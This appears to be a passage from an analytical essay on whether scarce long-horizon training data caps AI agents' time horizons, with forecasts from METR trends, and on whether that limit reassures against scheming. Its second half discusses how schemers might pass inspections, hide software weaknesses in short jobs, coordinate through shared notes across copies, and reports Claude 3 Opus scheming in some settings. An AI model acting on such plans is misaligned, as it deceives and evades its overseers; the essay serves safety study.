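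The kind of work also matters outside research. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, even though price ought to reflect the hours involved.

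Failures on short work are the most informative evidence about the data-limit hypothesis. An agent that finishes a day-long benchmark task but fails at a 20-minute job inside a company probably lacks context, judgment or practice at that kind of job. A lack of long-range experience doesn't explain the failure, since the agent can complete a much longer task. Anyone who extrapolated the company figures and attributed the whole gap to scarce long data would therefore be counting failures that have little to do with length.

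### What a ceiling would look like

Under the strong form of the hypothesis, the horizon should stop growing near the longest span that the training data cover well, even while models keep getting better at short tasks. Success should also drop more sharply with task length in each new model, because it would rise towards 100% on tasks shorter than that span and stay near zero on longer ones. The 80% horizon would then catch up with the 50% horizon. Once developers added training data that cover longer spans, the horizon should start growing again.

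None of this has appeared so far. The doubling time has shortened since 2019. In March 2026, METR compared several ways of fitting its data and tested how well each predicted held-out results. The best predictions came from giving every model the same slope, whereas one would expect steeper curves for the newest models if they were near a ceiling. Fithian's curve also suggests that there is no ceiling within the range of the tasks, because a ceiling would make difficulty rise sharply for the longest tasks, and he found a nearly straight line there. Both analyses used task sets with little above a day's work, so neither could detect a ceiling at a month.

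November's estimate of 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days that METR found in January for models since 2024, but this is very weak evidence of a slowdown. The two estimates come from different tasks and periods, and changing the tasks alone had moved an earlier estimate by 20%.

The measured horizon could also level off while ability keeps rising, because a set of tasks that has become too easy can no longer separate a good model from a better one. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. If there is a real ceiling, forecasters could not estimate its height before models reached it. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, and METR points out that small differences in the early data can give very different final levels.

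### Why fast growth does not refute the weak form

Under the weak form, progress depends on how rare long spans are in training, and developers have been making them less rare. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public, and that most of the tasks lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs. A company that wanted a longer horizon could generate similar tasks or buy them from training-data firms. This would not have to involve cheating, since OpenAI has openly made some of these skills a priority. If horizons and the supply of long training tasks both doubled over the same period, the trend would be consistent with the weak form.

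Growth on tasks that developers target in training is weaker evidence about growth on tasks they don't target. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from different starting levels, which suggests that the improvement extends beyond the tasks in its chart. But developers may have been adding training data in those fields too.

Training on long tasks has not produced sudden leaps. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour task horizons by August 2025. Developers expanded it greatly, but the time horizons took to double only shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025. If a lack of practice on long tasks were the only obstacle, one might have expected a larger jump, although nobody outside the companies knows how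 long the new training episodes were.

The strong form predicts that horizons cannot far exceed the longest training episodes, so testing it requires knowing how long those episodes are. Without that information, a defender can always explain further growth in horizons by supposing that the episodes got longer too. If a developer published the length of its longest episodes alongside its agents' horizons, outsiders could see whether one kept pace with the other.

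### Adjusting a projection

Suppose a forecaster starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and wants to know when it will reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (about 2,000 hours). Reaching a month takes about two doublings, and reaching a year takes between five and six. The table shows the result under four assumptions. The 20% in the third row and the one-month limit in the fourth are only examples.

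| Assumption | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Doubling every 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| Weak form: 3.6 months for the next doubling, then each takes 20% longer than the last | July 2027 | August 2029 |
| Strong form: training experience covers spans up to one month | July 2027 | Not until developers have longer experience |

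The weak form hardly affects the near term, but it delays the working-year horizon by about 13 months because the rising cost of long episodes slows each doubling a little more. A forecaster who accepts it should therefore keep the recent trend for the next year or so, then lengthen the doubling time and allow for a wider range of late dates. The size of the adjustment depends on how fast spending on long episodes grows. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about the January revision, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A developer can multiply spending on reinforcement learning many times over while it is a small share of the budget, but later it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The November figure is also about tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

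Under the strong form, the forecaster has to estimate instead when developers will have enough training experience at each task length. This may happen sooner than one would expect from the hours people need, because agents work faster. A task that takes a person a month might need only days of training time per attempt, provided a program can simulate the work and grade it. Training could not be shortened this way for work that has to wait for customers, experiments or courts.

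The evidence for a ceiling is thin, so it makes more sense to treat the strong form as a risk than as a central assumption. Someone who gives it a 10% chance should put the probability of year-long horizons by any given date about a tenth lower, which makes the median date only slightly later.

### Forecasts that missed and forecasts still open

In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote the biological anchors forecast, gave a median prediction of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The next month, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December. The horizon was about a working week in November,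 well past her first median, but her revised guess may turn out too high.

Her first forecast was too low because she gave most weight to the slower long-run trend and only a little to the recent acceleration. A forecaster who had also lowered the estimate to account for the scarcity of long-range patterns in training data would have missed by more.

Cotra also suggests that horizons might soon grow even faster, because longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't sensibly share the work of debugging one failing test, since each step depends on the ones before it. An eight-hour job is a little easier to divide, and a project of several months nearly always has parts that different people can do at the same time. She describes many large software projects as "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If she is right, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady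 progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers, and a shortage of year-long training data would hardly matter.

She doubts that it will fully work. People on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that a list of tasks can't convey, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that sense might take two months. Completing 80-hour tasks reliably is also a much higher standard than a 50% horizon of 80 hours. With a slope like Opus 4.6's, an agent with an 80% horizon of 80 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 800 hours, more than four doublings beyond the November figure.

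Forecasts of full automation still differ widely. Cotra put the chance that AI would do all AI research and development by the end of 2026 at 10%, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. The post on tenfold growth gave a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The horizon would then be about 900 hours on the fastest projection in the table, or between five and six months of human work. But that projection only covers tasks that a computer can mark, which don't include choosing which research to pursue.

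## Goals pursued over long periods

An agent that loses track of long projects should also be bad at carrying out long plots against its users. The data-limit hypothesis might therefore offer some reassurance about scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The strength of that reassurance depends on which long-range abilities scheming requires.

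### Understanding, acting and caring

Understanding a long process, acting coherently over one, and caring how it turns out are three different things. A historian may know exactly how a canal company went bankrupt over forty years, yet never finish a book and have no interest in the future of canals. A harbour clerk may record the water level every morning for thirty years without knowing what makes it change or caring what happens after he retires. An old landowner may care a great deal whether her woodland is still standing in two hundred years, but know nothing about forestry and be unable to keep track of a week's appointments.

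The landowner can still sign the wood over to a trust this afternoon. In the same way, a model that can't run a project for a month could use each short job to favour whatever it expects to serve some distant aim. A limit on coherent action would make it worse at pursuing the aim, but would not stop it from having one. (The 2022 LessWrong post made a related distinction between how far a model predicts accurately and how far ahead a planner looks.)

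The data-limit hypothesis is mainly about acting and, to a lesser extent, understanding. Whether a model's goals extend to the far future depends on how training shapes them.

### Goals that reach past the episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" in *Scheming AIs* (2023) as the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about results. If the training signal depends only on what happens within ten minutes of an action, training will not correct a model that ignores everything later.

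Training can push an agent to pursue rewards over a longer period than the developer thinks. Suppose an agent makes one choice a day, either taking one point for itself or giving ten points to the next day's agent, and the developer treats each day as a separate episode. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which a simple training method taught agents to take the point, as the developer would expect. But Q-learning, even when set to ignore rewards from later days, sometimes taught agents to give points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time.

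His main argument against goals that reach beyond the episode is that training does not directly push models towards them, and penalises them whenever they reduce reward. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem, but its only goal is for someone to solve it eventually. It might spend the time writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. It would get a low score, and training would weaken the goal.

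Such goals might arise anyway, because goals don't have time limits by default. A model with the goal of solving a problem has no particular reason to drop that goal after five minutes, and training won't remove the goal if it never lowers the model's reward. A model may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps rather than calendar time. If it learns to finish a job within 100 clicks, that might take a minute in training but a month in an office where it has to wait for replies.

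Reflection is another possible source of long-term goals. A model might start with a jumble of habits and impulses that favour collecting gold coins, think about what it "really wants", and decide it wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have come to care about the very distant future this way. Carlsmith doubts that these people are a good guide to AI, since many capable people never organise their values through reflection, and many who do still choose short-term goals. He also worries that AI safety researchers who care about the distant future overestimate how natural it is to do so.

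Training might even extend a goal's time horizon because doing so raises the score. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity during the episode, and this sometimes lowers its score. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity over many years instead, it would have a reason to behave perfectly now, so that training would not change its goal. But training makes tiny adjustments, and each one has to improve the score. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and argues that no tiny change to the man's brain would make him devote himself to the distant future. He does not rule out that training could extend the goal this way, because people have made similar arguments against the evolution of the eye, which did evolve through small changes.

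Developers can also train against long-term goals by letting a model choose between a few coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalising it for waiting. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal may take the coins now to keep training from changing the goal.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on which motivations training favours, gives reasons why training might or might not produce AIs with long-term goals. An AI that wants paperclips in the distant future may behave in training exactly like one that wants high reward, because high reward serves both goals. Many different long-term goals lead to scheming, so training is more likely to find one of them, and schemers will try to pass the developer's inspections. But a schemer has to spend effort working out why good behaviour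 serves its goal, and it may misjudge whether a chance to seize power is real or a test. Its long-term goal might also fade if it never affects what the AI does in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how reflection changes an AI's motivations.

### How scarce long experience could encourage long-term goals

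Carlsmith thinks that training on longer episodes makes a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because the model gets used to thinking about long-term consequences and becomes better at predicting them. He describes part of this view as a hazy intuition that he can't justify. Even a month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about distant galaxies in five trillion years, and training would penalise the model for giving up reward during that month for their sake.

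If developers can't get enough long episodes, they have a reason to instil long-term goals deliberately, even though the shortage might seem to make such goals less likely. A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long trials, but it can reward actions that seem likely to raise profit later, as Cotra suggested. The agent may learn only to impress whoever scores it. If the method works as intended, though, the agent will care about results well beyond its training episodes, and the length of those episodes won't limit how far ahead it looks.

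Rewarding predictions is also less precise than rewarding results. A supervisor may correctly judge that a plan will make a company successful in three years but fail to see that it will do serious harm elsewhere. Training could then reward a harmful long-term goal as highly as the intended one. This is a reason to doubt that a shortage of long-range data makes AI safer overall.

### How models trade sooner against later

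Researchers have tried to measure how much language models value the future by offering them money. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a different sum, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. From many such choices they estimated M(n), the sum in *n* months that a model values as much as $1,000 now. The fraction of its value that money keeps after *n* months is then

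D(n) = 1,000 / M(n).

If $2,000 in a year is worth as much to the model as $1,000 now, D(12) is one half. Under exponential discounting, D(n) = e^(−kn), money loses the same fraction of its value every month, so 3% would be left after five years. Under hyperbolic discounting, D(n) = 1/(1 + kn), the fraction lost each month shrinks over time, so 17% would be left.

GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, as people's choices often do, and the fit improved with model size. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on future value, but the shape of the curve alone doesn't show this. A model whose curve falls to one half after a month would value money in five years at less than 2% of the same amount today. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

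Language models often choose inconsistently between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, showed no regular relationship between their choices, the length of the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

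*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Qwen3 models with a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure patience. The models discounted future rewards three to eight times less steeply than people do. Under the hyperbolic discounting formula, a reward would lose half its value after about 77 days for people and after roughly eight to twenty months for the models. Writing out their reasoning made the smaller model less patient and the larger one more patient.

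In another test, models had to judge an investment by a deadline between one and five years away. One option paid $20,000 in six months, and the other paid at least $100,000 in ten years, too late to count. The smaller Qwen3 model chose the late payment about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Of 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the sensible answer 95 to 100% of the time.

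A stated preference about imaginary money is weak evidence that a model has a goal that would guide its actions, and the evidence is even weaker when the preference changes with the wording. The results do show that a model can weigh outcomes ten years apart in one short prompt, without ten years of experience.

### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

A schemer would also have to keep its goal over time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned objective over time. Their agents managed investments for a fictional firm and were told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received news stories and emails that supported the opposite goal but did not order them to change.

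The drift score compares each run with one without this pressure. If an agent normally puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with an emissions goal. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only goal almost eliminated the drift.

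In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means of cutting emissions, then return to cutting emissions directly. The longest profit phase lasted 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the profit phase, though it was sometimes slow to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and nearly all the drift scores fell sharply. When they kept the steps but replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift increased with the number of steps. Agents seemed to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, much like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, but distance from the original instruction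 clearly explains little of the drift. These results give little support to the data-limit hypothesis.

Newer models drift less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 reliably resisted it across the investment tests. In a simulated emergency department, where the assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, most models recovered fully after taking over.

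A record of past behaviour can also lead an agent to keep pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Agents' tendency to copy their own history may explain both this persistence and their drift from new goals.

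Drift can also have a consistent direction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and then 12 programming tasks. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments contained arguments for speed, the model drifted little. It therefore drifted mainly towards security, which it apparently already valued.

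All three studies measured drift from goals that the researchers had put in the prompt, which weakens the case for treating drift as a protection against scheming. A schemer's goal would come from training and sit in the model's parameters, which affect every action. If the parameters and the prompt conflict, an agent that drifts from its prompt might be drifting towards its hidden goal.

### Whether failures are consistent

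The best evidence for reassurance comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who measured whether models fail in the same way each time. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a consistent mistake, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose an archer's arrows land on average 3 cm left of the target, with a typical scatter of 4 cm. The mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, and 64% of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. It would be low for a model that always pursued the same wrong goal and high for one that failed at random.

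The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models many times on science questions, software problems and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

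The result is relevant to long plots, but it has limits. A better archer who lands 1 cm off with a scatter of 2 cm has a total squared error of only 5, yet 80% of it is variance. Variance can therefore make up a growing share of error even as both random and consistent mistakes become fewer. The tests also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing on them. The worry about scheming concerns training that does reward the wrong thing, and the researchers warn that consistent error could come to dominate under such training as models become more capable.

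### How much reassurance the hypothesis offers

Some plots require an AI to stay coherent for a long time. An AI that had to win a manager's trust over six months, keep its lies consistent and adapt to each new suspicion would be doing a long task with little feedback. If agents are bad at honest work of that kind, they will probably be bad at dishonest work of that kind too. A scheming AI would also need to be much more reliable than the 50% success rate used to define the best-known time horizons, because one failure may expose it.

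Other plots are short. An agent could hide a weakness in a company's software during a ten-minute job, and the weakness might remain there for years. Waiting for such an opportunity doesn't require a long plan either, because the model can decide afresh on each job whether the chance is good enough, and behave well if it isn't.

An agent can also carry a goal forward by writing it down and rereading it, as it does with ordinary work. But notes are unreliable, as Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* with workplace rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders. Seven models never broke the rules while they could see them in full, but broke them 30% of the time after the software summarised the conversation. In 81 episodes that Chen examined more closely, no agent broke a rule that the summary had kept, while 40% broke a rule that it had left out.

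A secret goal kept only in notes would be just as easy to lose, and people could read it. But safety rules are often in the notes too. Summaries increased violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models usually follow anyway because of their training. If a harmful goal came from training, it might survive a summary that deleted the rules against acting on it.

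Many short-lived agents could also carry out a long plot together. Thousands of copies of a model can run at once with the same parameters, so if training has instilled a goal, every copy starts with it. Each could work towards the goal for an hour and leave its results for the next. The post on behavioural selection adds that copies might share a memory they can all read and change, and that a goal training never rewarded could spread through it.

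The drift experiments suggest that this would often go wrong, since agents that take over from a confused predecessor tend to inherit the confusion. Copies might also have different goals. According to the same post, Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes, but it has done so for animal welfare in some settings and to keep itself harmless in others. Human monitors could also find the shared notes. These obstacles would hinder a plot, but they come from unreliable handovers and conflicting motives, not from a shortage of long training data.

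Even if the strong form of the hypothesis is true, it rules out only plots that need long, continuous and adaptive effort. The weak form only delays those plots, and developers are working to remove the delay because customers want agents that can manage long projects. To rely on incoherence as a safeguard, a developer would have to test agents that have access to their notes and work together in many copies, with a goal that comes from training rather than from the prompt.
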